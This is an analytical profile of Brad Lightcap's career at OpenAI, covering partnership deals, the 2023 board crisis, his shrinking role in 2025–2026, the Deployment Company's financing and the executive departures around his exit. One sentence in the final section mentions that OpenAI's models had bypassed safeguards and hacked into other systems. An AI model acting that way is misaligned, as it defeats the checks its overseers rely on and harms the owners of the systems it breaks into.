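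Lightcap spoke for OpenAI in the announcements of its deals with Axel Springer, the Financial Times and, in August 2024, the magazine publisher Condé Nast. Altman did so in the News Corp announcement. Lightcap was the public face of several agreements, but communications staff often draft such quotations, and the quotations do not show who negotiated the price. Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, was also discussing the negotiations publicly by January 2024. The only published link between Lightcap and the Mattel deal is a prepared statement too.

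### Offices abroad

OpenAI opened its first foreign office in London in 2023 and its first Asian office in Tokyo the following spring. A photograph with Reuters' *OpenAI COO to lead global growth push in expanded role, Altman says* (2025) shows Lightcap speaking at a press conference about the Tokyo opening on April 15, 2024. Local offices help with sales because large customers often want staff who speak their language, know their country's rules and work the same hours.

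OpenAI then expanded in Brazil, Australia and India, according to AllMind AI. Altman formally put Lightcap in charge of international growth in March 2025, as part of a wider mandate, but Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, presented the plans for the Seoul opening that May.

Lightcap discussed India in more detail in an interview that PoweredbyAI reposted as *OpenAI COO says ‘we have not yet really seen AI penetrate enterprise’*. He said India ranked only fourth in Asia for enterprise seats, which is low for such a populous country. OpenAI planned offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru, probably for sales and customer work. Lightcap answered "Never say never" when the interviewer asked whether the offices would also employ technical staff.

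### The hardware startup io

His connection to io is much weaker. OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to buy io, a hardware startup co-founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design. Altman and Ive presented the acquisition together. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Lightcap's "fingerprints" were on io's integration into OpenAI, but its only support was that he had publicly welcomed io's team, which any senior executive might do. Lightcap may have helped with the contract or with merging the two companies, as COOs often do, but the welcome doesn't show that he did.

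### When the board fired Altman

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, less than three months after the launch of ChatGPT Enterprise. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples, so customers and staff did not know whether he had hidden fraud, a leak of their data or a dangerous model.

In a memo to staff the next morning, Lightcap wrote that Altman's firing was not a response to "malfeasance" or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety, security or privacy practices. He blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. He also assured staff that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership, and he backed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board had named interim CEO. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) includes the full memo.

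Sutskever, a board member, had suggested at a staff meeting that the firing was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Some employees took this to mean that the board thought the company was moving too fast. Lightcap contradicted that reading in his memo, writing that management could say so "definitively".

Later evidence supports much of the memo but not its certainty. Fortune (2024) reported that the law firm WilmerHale, which examined 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people for the company, found a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the board. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, concerns about product safety, finances or statements to customers did not cause the firing. This is close to what Lightcap had written, but OpenAI did not publish a full report that outsiders could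 check. A loss of trust is also more serious than poor communication, because hearing from a chief executive more often will not reassure directors who doubt what he tells them.

Toner's 2024 account is harder to reconcile with the memo. Besides her complaint about the Startup Fund, which Lightcap managed, she said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Nothing public shows that Lightcap knew of either complaint when he wrote the memo.

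By Sunday Lightcap was working to bring Altman back. Bloomberg reported that he, Murati and Kwon were pushing for a new board. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video service Twitch, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who would follow him. On Monday 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. During these days Lightcap estimated that buying out employees' shares would cost at least $25 billion, which suggests he was also preparing for a mass move to Microsoft. Altman returned on November 22 with a mostly new board.

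The employees' threat, Microsoft's offer and pressure from investors gave the directors strong reasons to give way, and Lightcap was one of several executives negotiating with them. The record therefore doesn't support the claim in *The Invisible Architect* that the company survived largely because of his crisis management. His memo was useful, though, because the board had explained so little.

Staff had money at stake as well as their jobs. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and a scandal or a collapse could have ended it. Customers who were moving their internal documents and daily work onto ChatGPT needed to know that OpenAI would still exist the following month, and that nobody had mishandled their data. The Information reported that more than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic, a rival, that weekend. ChatGPT Enterprise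 had four times as many users by spring as in January, so either few customers left for good or new ones soon outnumbered those who did.

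## How did his job change between March 2025 and August 2026?

Lightcap's job at OpenAI was at its largest in the spring of 2025. On March 24, Altman put him in charge of the company's business and day-to-day operations without changing his title. Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) that Lightcap would lead "global deployment", with a focus on business strategy, key partnerships, infrastructure and "operational excellence". The job included international expansion and the partnerships with Microsoft and Apple, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI expands COO's role as Altman focuses on research and products* (2025). Altman planned to spend more of his own time on the technical side.

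The next morning Fortune asked whether Lightcap could become OpenAI's next chief executive. The question was partly a joke, since it opened a chatty newsletter that summed up his new duties as "CEO stuff". The newsletter compared him to the deputies of other famous founders, among them Tim Cook at Apple and Sheryl Sandberg at Facebook. Of those two, only Cook went on to run the company, so the comparison is little help in predicting whether Lightcap would. Altman didn't mention a successor in his announcement.

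### A boss between Lightcap and Altman

Six weeks later, on May 7, Altman announced that Fidji Simo would become chief executive of a new Applications division. Her responsibilities overlapped heavily with those he had just given Lightcap. In his message to staff (OpenAI, 2025), Altman described Applications as a group of existing "business and operational teams" responsible for how OpenAI's research reaches the world. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role* that Simo would also run the teams that built and marketed the products.

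Altman's message did not mention Lightcap. Siegler, who writes the technology site Spyglass, pointed out that a COO would normally do the job Altman was describing, and that OpenAI already had one.

Altman may have been in talks with Simo before he expanded Lightcap's job. She had been on OpenAI's board for a year, and he wrote that a leak had forced him to announce her appointment a few weeks earlier than he had hoped. Companies usually take months to recruit an executive at that level. If the talks had begun by March, Altman gave Lightcap the wider duties knowing that someone else might soon oversee them.

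Unlike Lightcap, Simo had run a large company and taken it public, in 2023. Kahn also cited a report in The Information that Altman had told people he did not want to run all of OpenAI for much longer. If he wanted to hand over half of a company that might later go public, her experience was an obvious reason to choose her.

Simo started in August 2025. At the end of her first week, *The power shift inside OpenAI*, a newsletter from The Verge, reported that she would probably oversee most of the company's roughly 3,000 employees. The executives likely to report to her included Lightcap, finance chief Sarah Friar and chief product officer Kevin Weil, though the newsletter said OpenAI had not finalised the reporting lines. It also described Lightcap as closely aligned with Altman, and gave that as one reason Simo's team would be hard to manage.

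Altman kept research, computing and safety under himself. By August, Brockman was overseeing Stargate, the project to build huge data centres for OpenAI. If "infrastructure" in Lightcap's March mandate meant data centres, he had little or no authority over them five months later. But the word may have meant something smaller, such as the company's internal systems.

Lightcap almost certainly reported to Altman until Simo arrived, because Altman personally announced Lightcap's duties and COOs nearly always report to the chief executive. From August 2025 Lightcap very probably reported to Simo. The Verge's newsletter described this only as a plan, but when he changed jobs in April 2026, Simo announced the change as one of three updates about her organisation. She would have had no reason to include it if he had worked outside her organisation.

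### A sales chief below him

Denise Dresser became chief revenue officer in December 2025, taking over work that Lightcap had supervised for years. She had spent more than a decade building and leading sales organisations at Salesforce, one of the largest sellers of business software. The executive quoted in OpenAI's announcement was Simo, not Lightcap.

eWeek reported that Dresser started out under Lightcap. Simo's wording four months later fits that report, because she presented her direct supervision of Dresser as part of a new arrangement. Lightcap was therefore still responsible for sales at the start of 2026. But he now supervised a sales chief with far more experience of large sales teams than he had, and he reported to an executive whose remit also included sales.

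### The memo of April 3, 2026

Simo announced the reorganisation in a memo to staff on April 3, 2026. OpenAI had recently changed her title to chief executive of AGI deployment. *OpenAI’s AGI boss is taking a leave of absence* (Field, 2026) includes the full memo, so readers can trace each piece of work from one executive to another.

| Work | Before | After April 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and the other commercial teams | Lightcap | Dresser, reporting to Simo |
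| Government work and OpenAI for Countries | Lightcap | The strategy organisation, under Jason Kwon |
| Complex deals and investments, including the Deployment Company | Lightcap | Lightcap, reporting to Altman |
| Oversight of business and operations | Simo | Kwon, Friar and Dresser, during Simo's medical leave |
| Product | Simo | Brockman, during Simo's medical leave |
| Marketing | Kate Rouch | Gary Briggs as interim head, reporting to Kwon |

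Dresser took over nearly all of Lightcap's duties as COO. Friar inherited none of them, but joined Kwon and Dresser in covering for Simo, who expected to be away for several weeks. Hinchliffe (2026) likewise described the three as taking on aspects of Simo's work. Reports that combined the two changes gave the impression that OpenAI had split the COO's duties among three people.

Simo moved OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build data centres for AI, to Kwon's organisation along with the rest of the company's government work. She gave Dresser everything else in Lightcap's "scope" without listing it. This presumably included international expansion. It is less clear who became responsible for the partnerships with Microsoft and Apple, because a renegotiation with Microsoft could count either as commercial work or as one of the complex deals that Lightcap kept.

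Simo named no new COO, and Dresser remained chief revenue officer, Axios reported. Dresser's reporting line changed again in early July, when Brockman took over the revenue organisation after Simo gave up her full-time post, according to Fortune (2026). Lightcap already reported to Altman by then, and there is no published sign that this changed before he resigned.

### Was the move a demotion?

Simo wrote that Lightcap had "decided to transition into a new role". She explained that he had been OpenAI's "go-to for complex deals and investments across the company" and could now put all his energy into them. She thanked him for what he had "built and driven" as COO.

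The explanation is plausible given his background in mergers and startup investing, but it does not explain why he had to give up the rest of his job. Many COOs negotiate large deals while other people run sales, and he could have done the same with Dresser running sales.

By most ordinary measures, he had less authority after the reorganisation. He lost the title of COO, and Dresser, who had worked under him for four months, took over his commercial teams. He also had no part in covering for Simo, although a COO would normally be the obvious person to run a company's business side while its head was on leave.

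That last point may be partly a coincidence. Simo wrote that she had not missed a day of work until she took time off for medical tests shortly before a company break, and that after seeing the results she was convinced she needed treatment. Her leave therefore seems to have come up quickly, and Lightcap and Altman could have agreed on his new job before anyone knew she would be away.

In another respect Lightcap moved up, from two steps below the top of the company to reporting directly to Altman again. In its report on the change, the Financial Times described him as one of Altman's top lieutenants, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Operations Chief Changes Jobs Amid IPO Preparations*. The main project he kept, the Deployment Company, was also important to OpenAI because it was a new way of selling to companies, which was part of the core business. That spring OpenAI was cutting back on side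 ventures, including its video generator, Sora, to concentrate on its core business, and Simo had warned staff against "side quests".

Simo's use of the word "decided" doesn't establish whether Lightcap chose the change himself. She used the same word in the memo about Rouch, the marketing chief, who was stepping down to recover from cancer and had evidently made her own choice. But companies also write that executives have decided to move when someone has asked them to. It is fair to call the change a large reduction in Lightcap's responsibilities, but the memo doesn't contain the evidence needed to call it a demotion in the usual sense, meaning that his superiors imposed it on him.

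### The Deployment Company

The only special project Simo named was the Deployment Company, or DeployCo, which OpenAI launched on May 11, 2026. It sends engineers to work inside businesses and build AI systems for them. Much of its money comes from private equity firms, which raise funds from investors such as pension schemes, buy companies, try to make them more valuable and sell them, usually after several years. The companies a firm owns are its portfolio.

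OpenAI wanted the private equity firms' portfolio companies as customers, as well as the firms' money. It had just finished raising $122 billion from investors on March 31, according to PYMNTS, so another $4 billion was a small addition. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) reported that the firms agreed to make those companies available as customers.

This access is valuable because selling to large companies one at a time is slow. OpenAI's enterprise sales took four to six months on average, according to Hott. If a private equity firm owns 50 companies, OpenAI can pitch the firm once, and the firm, which appoints the companies' directors, can press all 50 to try the product. The investment and consulting firms behind DeployCo sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, according to OpenAI (2026). AllMind AI reported that OpenAI was adding nine enterprise clients a week in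 mid-2025. At that pace, OpenAI would have needed more than four years to sign up 2,000.

An introduction may not lead to a contract, and some of those businesses probably used OpenAI's products already. Even if all 2,000 businesses each spent $1 million a year on OpenAI's models at first, a generous assumption for the smaller ones, the total would be $2 billion a year, roughly what OpenAI was already taking in every month in early 2026. TPG, the private equity firm that led the investment, is betting on a much larger market. Peter McGoohan, a partner there, expects AI services to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars eventually.

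### Who invested, and at what price

OpenAI's announcement confirms the main facts reporters had already published. DeployCo started with more than $4 billion from 19 firms led by TPG, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as its closest partners. Besides private equity firms, the 19 include the bank Goldman Sachs, the Spanish bank BBVA and the consultancies McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini. OpenAI named only 15 of them. Advent's *OpenAI launches the OpenAI Deployment Company to help businesses build around intelligence*, its version of the announcement, adds Thrive, which had already invested in OpenAI.

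Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reported a "pre-money" valuation of $10 billion, which is the value a company and its investors agree on before the new money arrives. OpenAI's announcement does not include this figure. Adding $4 billion in cash brings the total to $14 billion. If the full $4 billion bought new shares at the agreed price, the investors would own 4/14 of DeployCo, or about 29 percent.

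The true figure is probably a little different because OpenAI was also putting in money. The Next Web reported that OpenAI contributed $500 million at the start and could add another $1 billion later. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture* described the option as "up to $1.5 billion", which could mean either the extra amount or the total. The reports also don't make clear whether the $4 billion includes OpenAI's first $500 million.

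| Assumption | Calculation | Outside investors' share |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investors supplied all $4 billion, and OpenAI bought no new shares | 4 / 14 | About 29 percent |
| OpenAI's $500 million came on top of the $4 billion | 4 / 14.5 | About 28 percent |
| OpenAI's $500 million was part of the $4 billion | 3.5 / 14 | 25 percent |

Assuming OpenAI owned the venture before the investment, all three results leave it with well over half, which is consistent with its statement that it holds a majority.

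Axios and The Next Web reported that OpenAI guaranteed the outside investors a return of at least 17.5 percent a year, so they will not simply receive about a quarter of the profits. The Next Web said the guarantee would run for five years, and Axios said the deal also caps the investors' profits. An investor who put in $100 million would be due $17.5 million a year, or $87.5 million over five years, plus the original stake. If OpenAI let the return compound and paid it at the end, the $100 million would grow to about $224 million. On $4 billion, the guarantee comes to $700 million a year.

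The arrangement is more like a high-interest loan than an ordinary investment in a new company, whose backers can lose everything. The guaranteed return also makes the $10 billion valuation less informative, because it gives investors less reason to argue about the price of their shares. In addition, DeployCo had almost no business of its own to value when they agreed on that figure.

OpenAI's investors in 2019 also accepted a cap, but they risked losing everything. In the deal with the private equity firms, OpenAI carries the risk of a bad result. The Next Web worried that the firms would also take an unusually large share if DeployCo did extremely well. The cap Axios reported should limit that share, so OpenAI is more exposed to failure, when it would owe the firms their return without having earned the profits to pay it.

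### What the engineers do inside a customer

DeployCo's staff are mostly "forward-deployed engineers", programmers who work inside a customer's business. Palantir, a data analysis company, made the method well known. According to OpenAI's announcement, an engagement starts with a study of where AI could be most useful. The customer's managers then pick a small number of tasks. The engineers design and test a system for each one, connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data and software, and put the result into daily use.

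A team usually has one to five engineers and stays for months or years, according to 赵, in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report from late July 2026. In the summary's most detailed example, a team at the bank BBVA had spent months on an AI tool for analysing the risk that borrowers will not repay. An OpenAI engineer showed them another way to build it, which included AI agents that check other agents' work. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60 percent to 80 percent.

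This is an improvement on a task the bank had struggled with alone, but the tool is wrong one time in five, so a person still needs to check its work. BBVA is also one of DeployCo's investors, and the engineer came from OpenAI's existing in-house programme, so the example shows what such an engineer can do but is not evidence of how well DeployCo performs.

DeployCo buys companies to get enough engineers. On the day it launched, it agreed to acquire Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 specialists and customers such as the supermarket chain Tesco. In July it agreed to buy Northslope, which would add hundreds more, according to *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI also planned to lend DeployCo some of its own engineers.

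Technical skill may not be enough. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at Gartner, argued that AI laboratories lack access to boards and senior executives and cannot discuss in depth how a whole business should change. OpenAI responded that it regularly talks to boards about AI strategy. Its investors also help address these weaknesses, since private equity firms sit on the boards of the companies they own and consultancies advise executives. In Axios's view, OpenAI had persuaded the consultancies to pay for a business that would take away their customers.

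### Who controls it and who runs it

OpenAI controls DeployCo. It owns a majority stake and, according to The Next Web, also holds super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares. OpenAI describes DeployCo as a standalone business unit that will also operate "as an extension of OpenAI", so customers can deal with either or both.

It is less clear who manages DeployCo day to day. OpenAI's announcement named no chief executive. 赵 identifies Arnaud Fournier as DeployCo's chief technology officer. Fournier had spent four years at OpenAI leading its team of more than 100 forward-deployed engineers. Channel Insider's *OpenAI DeployCo Expands Enterprise AI Services Push* quotes Dresser as the company's representative at the launch. Her involvement makes sense, because DeployCo sells to the same kinds of businesses as the commercial teams she had taken over from Lightcap.

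### Does the deal tie companies to one supplier?

Critics of such ventures worry that they make customers dependent on one AI laboratory. In its report on the April reorganisation, Axios wrote that the laboratories want portfolio companies to get "hooked" on a model and then grow into big customers. The Next Web called the portfolios a "captive" customer base.

The dependence could develop without any rule against using a competitor. Suppose OpenAI's engineers spend a year building a system that handles an insurer's claims. They write its instructions for OpenAI's models, test it on them and connect it to the insurer's records. If OpenAI then raises its prices, or a rival releases a better model, the insurer has to repeat much of the testing before it can switch. It may also have lost the people who understood the system best, since they worked for OpenAI. Private equity ownership adds a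 conflict of interest, because the firm pressing the insurer to use OpenAI has invested in an OpenAI venture.

Supporters reply that many companies currently get too little out of AI for dependence to be their main problem. Fournier said the gap between what models can do and how people use them had never been wider, and McGoohan said DeployCo was solving fundamental problems in how businesses adopt AI. A manager whose staff had failed to build a working tool might reasonably accept a harder switch later to get a tool that works now.

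The private equity firms' incentives offer some further protection. They make most of their money by selling portfolio companies for more than they paid, and a buyer will pay less for a company stuck with an expensive contract. The cap on their DeployCo profits also limits what they could gain by steering business to OpenAI. Some backers have not committed to one laboratory. Goldman Sachs, for example, invested in a similar Anthropic venture at about the same time.

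The objection still has force. A customer can have a working system and still be dependent on OpenAI, and OpenAI advertises the close fit between DeployCo's systems and its own future models as an advantage. How serious the problem is depends on contract terms that OpenAI's announcement leaves out, such as whether a customer owns the finished system and may run it on another company's models.

### Lightcap's part in the deal

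Lightcap's assignment to DeployCo is well documented, but there is almost no record of what he did on it. Simo gave him responsibility for the "DeployCo effort" in writing. The Next Web wrote in August that his "fingerprints" were on the venture, but it did not describe any meeting he held, term he negotiated or investor he brought in. OpenAI's launch announcement does not mention him.

The dates suggest that he worked on DeployCo before it became his main job. The press had reported its $10 billion valuation by April 3, so someone at OpenAI had been discussing terms with investors while he was still COO. He was most likely the one, because Simo described him as the company's usual choice for complex deals. OpenAI launched the venture less than six weeks after the memo, and he must have spent much of that time on it, since it was his assignment and he had few other known duties.

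The plan also matches the preference he expressed in August 2025 for specialist AI firms over established consultancies, since Tomoro is a specialist. But other people at OpenAI probably shared that preference, and Fournier had been doing this work for years.

It is reasonable to credit Lightcap with overseeing the negotiations, but it is unclear who designed the guaranteed return or recruited the 19 investors. He left OpenAI before DeployCo produced results. At the end of July, less than two weeks before he resigned, it was still choosing its first customers.

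## Why did he leave, and what has he started?

Lightcap said he was leaving to start something new, but he wrote very little about why he no longer wanted to stay. Four other explanations are possible: his job had already shrunk, he had just had a chance to sell shares, OpenAI was changing its leaders before its IPO, or he disagreed with the company about safety or its direction. Several of these could be true at once. The evidence best fits a voluntary exit by an executive whose main job had ended in April, and there is almost no evidence of a dispute over safety.

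### His own account

In his farewell letter, Lightcap wrote that he had been thinking for several months about what came next. The plan is believable because he had spent a decade around people founding companies, first at Y Combinator and then as manager of the OpenAI Startup Fund. He also offered to stay for a few weeks to hand over his work, which suggests that nobody was rushing him to leave.

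Executives who are losing a job often say they are leaving to start something, because it spares both sides an awkward explanation. A plan for a new venture also doesn't explain why Lightcap left in the summer of 2026. He could have founded a company in 2024, when investors were just as eager to back people from OpenAI, but he stayed. His account is probably true, but something else must have influenced the timing.

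### The smaller job

The most obvious possible reason for his departure is the April 2026 reorganisation, which took away most of his work as COO. Open Magazine described his resignation as "the closing of a transition that had already begun".

The dates support that reading. He resigned four months after the reorganisation and three months after OpenAI launched the Deployment Company, so by August he had finished the largest known part of his new job. The "past few months" he had spent considering his future would also have begun around the time his old job ended.

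Chris Malone, OpenAI's head of data centres, left the same month after a similar change in who he reported to. He had gone from reporting to Brockman to reporting to a vice president, Sachin Katti, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. At least three people now share Malone's work. The two changes differed, though, because Malone moved down a level, while Lightcap went back to reporting directly to Altman.

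Alternatively, Lightcap's wish to leave may have led to the reorganisation. He may have told Altman in the spring that he wanted to leave eventually, and then taken a job with fewer people to manage because it would be easier to hand over. No public evidence shows whether he decided to leave before or after the reorganisation.

### The $7 billion share sale

Lightcap announced he was leaving a day after OpenAI closed a tender offer for $7 billion of its employees' shares, The Next Web reported. The sale may have made it easier for him to go.

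Employees of a private company can own shares worth millions of dollars but have no easy way to sell them, because the shares do not trade on a public market. A tender offer gives them a chance to sell. The buyer and the company set a price, a deadline and often a limit on how much each person may sell, and employees decide how many shares to offer.

OpenAI bought the shares itself this time, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, which drew on a Bloomberg report. In some earlier tender offers, the buyers were outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank. The price valued the company at $852 billion, about the same as in its March funding round. Since no outsider was buying, the sale is not new evidence of what investors thought OpenAI was worth in August. OpenAI could easily afford the $7 billion, which was about 6 percent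 of the $122 billion it had raised in March.

Employees usually have two financial reasons to stay until an IPO. They earn their shares over several years, a process called vesting, and lose any unvested shares if they leave early. They also may be unable to sell even their vested shares until the company goes public.

Suppose an executive has $50 million in vested shares and another $10 million that will vest over the next two years. Without a tender offer, an executive who leaves forfeits the $10 million and has to wait for the IPO to sell the rest. If the executive first sells $20 million of the vested shares in a tender offer, they leave with that cash and $30 million in shares to sell later. They still forfeit the $10 million, but they can buy a house or fund the first year of a new company before the IPO.

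OpenAI had also made it safer for employees to leave before selling all their shares. Its earlier tender offers put former employees at a disadvantage and penalised those who had joined competitors. In June 2024 it told staff that current and former employees could take part equally in its annual tender offers, as Fortune (2024) reported, citing CNBC. Former employees were among those who sold shares in August 2026.

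Lightcap probably kept whatever shares he had earned over eight years at OpenAI and hadn't sold, because vested shares normally still belong to a person who resigns. He may have given up some unvested shares. The Next Web wrote that executives do not usually "walk away from a pre-IPO cap table without a reason", but someone who resigns normally stays on the cap table, which is the list of who owns a company's shares.

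### How much could he have made?

Two former employees told Forlini that many people, including some outside leadership, had each made around $10 million from the buyouts. The claim is plausible, since $7 billion would cover 700 payouts of that size.

It also resembles what happened in the previous sale, in October 2025. More than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to Parameter, or just under $11 million each on average. About 75 people sold the maximum of $30 million. OpenAI had raised that limit from $10 million because investors wanted more shares.

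Forlini presumed that Lightcap's payout was much larger than $10 million, since he had joined early and had years to accumulate shares. That guess is reasonable, but no public record shows how many shares he owned or whether he sold any. OpenAI's registration statement may not include this information when it becomes public. Such documents list the holdings of directors, top executives and the largest shareholders, and Lightcap may no longer be any of these.

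Companies also use tender offers to keep employees. Fortune (2025) said the October sale, which valued OpenAI at $500 billion, might help it keep staff whom Meta was tempting with pay packages above $100 million. Employees could have sold more than $10 billion of shares but sold about two-thirds of that or less, so many evidently preferred to wait for a higher price.

Lightcap was COO at the time of that sale and stayed for another ten months, so a chance to sell shares was not enough to make him leave in 2025. The August sale better explains when he left than why, because an executive who already planned to go would have had good reason to wait until it closed.

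### When will OpenAI go public?

The expected IPO date was also getting later. In June 2026, the month OpenAI filed its confidential draft, Altman told staff to expect an IPO "within the next year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026).

OpenAI had aimed to go public in the second half of 2026 and had hired bankers and lawyers. By late June it was leaning towards 2027, The Decoder wrote, citing The New York Times. Technology shares were volatile, and SpaceX's shares had performed poorly after its record IPO. Altman also wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, and his advisers doubted that OpenAI could get it in 2026.

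The Decoder put OpenAI's previous valuation at $730 billion, while other reports put it at $852 billion. The difference is exactly the $122 billion raised in March, so the lower figure is almost certainly the company's value before that investment and the higher one its value afterwards.

Sarah Friar, the finance chief, gave staff a firmer date for the IPO about a week after Lightcap's announcement. She told them OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). She called the IPO "another fundraise" and said the money from March gave the company flexibility. On November 4, Brockman also said OpenAI would be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

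When Lightcap resigned, the IPO could have been more than a year away, and employees usually have to wait about another six months after a listing before they can sell shares. If he had meant to stay until the IPO, the delay meant staying much longer than a few more months. There is no evidence that he had such a plan, but the delay came while he was considering his future.

By November OpenAI was negotiating a funding round of about $30 billion that could value it above $1.4 trillion, according to Kitson. Excluding the new money, that is roughly 60 percent more than the August price. Anyone who kept their shares would gain from the increase, including Lightcap if he kept any.

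### Who else left in 2026?

Lightcap was one of many senior people to leave, and their circumstances varied. The table covers the main departures up to late August.

| Group | Person and post | Date | Stated reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | Kate Rouch, chief marketing officer | April | Recovering from cancer |
| Illness | Fidji Simo, chief executive of AGI deployment | July 9 | Worsening chronic illness; became a part-time adviser |
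| New venture | Kevin Weil, head of OpenAI for Science | April 17 | Launched a drug-chemistry company in October |
| New venture | Brad Lightcap, head of special projects | August 11 | "To start something new" |
| Safety and ethics | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | July | Left as OpenAI put safety and research under one executive |
| Safety and ethics | Joshua Achiam, chief futurist | July | Announced in the same week as Simo and Heidecke |
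| Safety and ethics | Sandhini Agarwal, former leader of safety teams | July | No known reason |
| Safety and ethics | Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics | July; reported August 10 | Left without a public announcement |
| Products | Bill Peebles, head of Sora | April 17 | OpenAI had dropped Sora |
| Products | Srinivas Narayanan, technology chief for business applications | April 17 | Announced on the same day as Weil and Peebles |
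| Sales | Barret Zoph, head of enterprise sales | June | Left five months after returning to OpenAI |
| Sales | Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer | August 13 | OpenAI named a replacement |
| Sales | Kaylin Voss, head of sales in the Americas | August | Resigned a week after Dresser, her former boss |
| Data centres | Peter Hoeschele, Shameez Hemani and Anuj Saharan, leaders of Stargate | Between April and mid-July | Moved to Meta |
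| Data centres | Chris Malone, head of data centres | Confirmed August 24 | OpenAI had already divided his job |

Simo has postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, which makes the heart race when a person stands up. She told staff on July 9 that it had worsened, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. The article also names three other people who left in 2026: research vice president Jerry Tworek, researcher Max Schwarzer, and Joanne Jang, who led work on how the models behave.

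TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI hit by further round of management departures* (2026) gives the date of the three April exits, and 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) reports the move to Meta. Voss had been at OpenAI for only five months, according to The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns*. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing* reports that OpenAI confirmed Malone's exit without giving a reason.

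Published totals differ because there is no agreed definition of a senior executive. 智东西 counted at least 11 departures between April and mid-July. According to TechRadar, Business Insider had counted 13 for the year by August 21, which made Malone the fourteenth.

The Next Web made two mistakes in its August 11 story. It called Lightcap the ninth senior figure to leave since spring, but it listed nine people who had left before him, so he was the tenth. It also wrote that OpenAI's valuation had quadrupled over roughly the same four months, but the March funding round and the August tender offer both valued the company at $852 billion.

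### Was OpenAI clearing out its leaders?

Axios attributed the changes more to strategy than to the general movement of talent between AI companies. One of its sources said Brockman was getting involved at every level to build a leadership team that could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic in sales to businesses. Another anonymous source called the departures a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership".

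The second source was talking about the group, and Axios did not attribute any criticism of Lightcap by name to that person. The description can't be right for everyone who left, because Simo and Rouch were ill. "Long-overdue" is also an odd way to describe Dresser's exit after nine months. If this was a clear-out, OpenAI was mostly removing people it had recently chosen. Fortune (2026) reported that only one of the four experienced women OpenAI recruited to lead its business side, Friar, was still in her original role by August 13. That hiring had begun only about two years earlier.

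OpenAI had reason to want better results. According to Dina, Anthropic overtook it in revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's losses widened. In July, Altman wrote that the company had not had its best 12 months and that this was "mostly my fault", according to CTech.

It is hard to say how much Lightcap was responsible for that result. He handed sales to Dresser on April 3, three days into the quarter, but large contracts took four to six months to close, so OpenAI's new revenue that spring depended partly on work done under him. It would be fair to hold him partly responsible, but there is no evidence that Altman or Brockman did.

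The timing also makes it less likely that OpenAI pushed Lightcap out in August. He no longer ran sales, so if Brockman wanted new people in charge of sales, Brockman had to replace Dresser, and he did so that week.

A company can plan a change of leadership without firing anyone. If it is about to go public, it wants executives who will stay for some time afterwards, because a resignation soon after an IPO can unsettle new shareholders. An executive who is unsure about staying may therefore agree to leave before the IPO. Lightcap may have done this, but as head of special projects he mattered less to new shareholders than he would have as COO.

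Brockman told CNBC that the exits were not "actually that atypical" and that people examined every departure because OpenAI received so much attention, according to Outlook Business. His comments are compatible with Axios's account, since a company can replace some of its leaders on purpose and still lose people at a normal rate. TechRadar, however, treated them as a denial of that account.

He had a point about the attention, since Malone reported to a vice president, and most companies could lose someone at that level without making international news. OpenAI also had a long history of losing senior people. At least 12 senior executives left in 2025, and only two of its 11 co-founders remained by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*.

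Departures had become more frequent, though. Thirteen by August 21 would mean about 20 over a full year, compared with 12 or more in 2025. The comparison is rough because different outlets made the two counts. Some investors were worried enough to raise the departures before the IPO, and Brockman answered without figures they could compare with other companies.

### Did he disagree about safety or direction?

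The suspicion of a safety dispute comes mostly from the timing. Four people with past or present safety and ethics posts left in the weeks before Lightcap's announcement, and Semafor reported his exit together with three of theirs. OpenAI was also under scrutiny in those weeks because its models had bypassed safeguards and hacked into other systems.

OpenAI was also reorganising its safety work. An executive in charge of both research and safety would take over Heidecke's responsibilities, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). Critics of such arrangements worry that someone responsible for finishing a model will be less willing to delay it over safety. Axios cited a Wired report that the reorganisation of the teams overseeing OpenAI's most powerful models was messy.

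None of this involved Lightcap directly. He worked on finance, sales and deals. The confident tone of his letter would be odd from someone leaving in alarm, even if he wrote it to avoid controversy.

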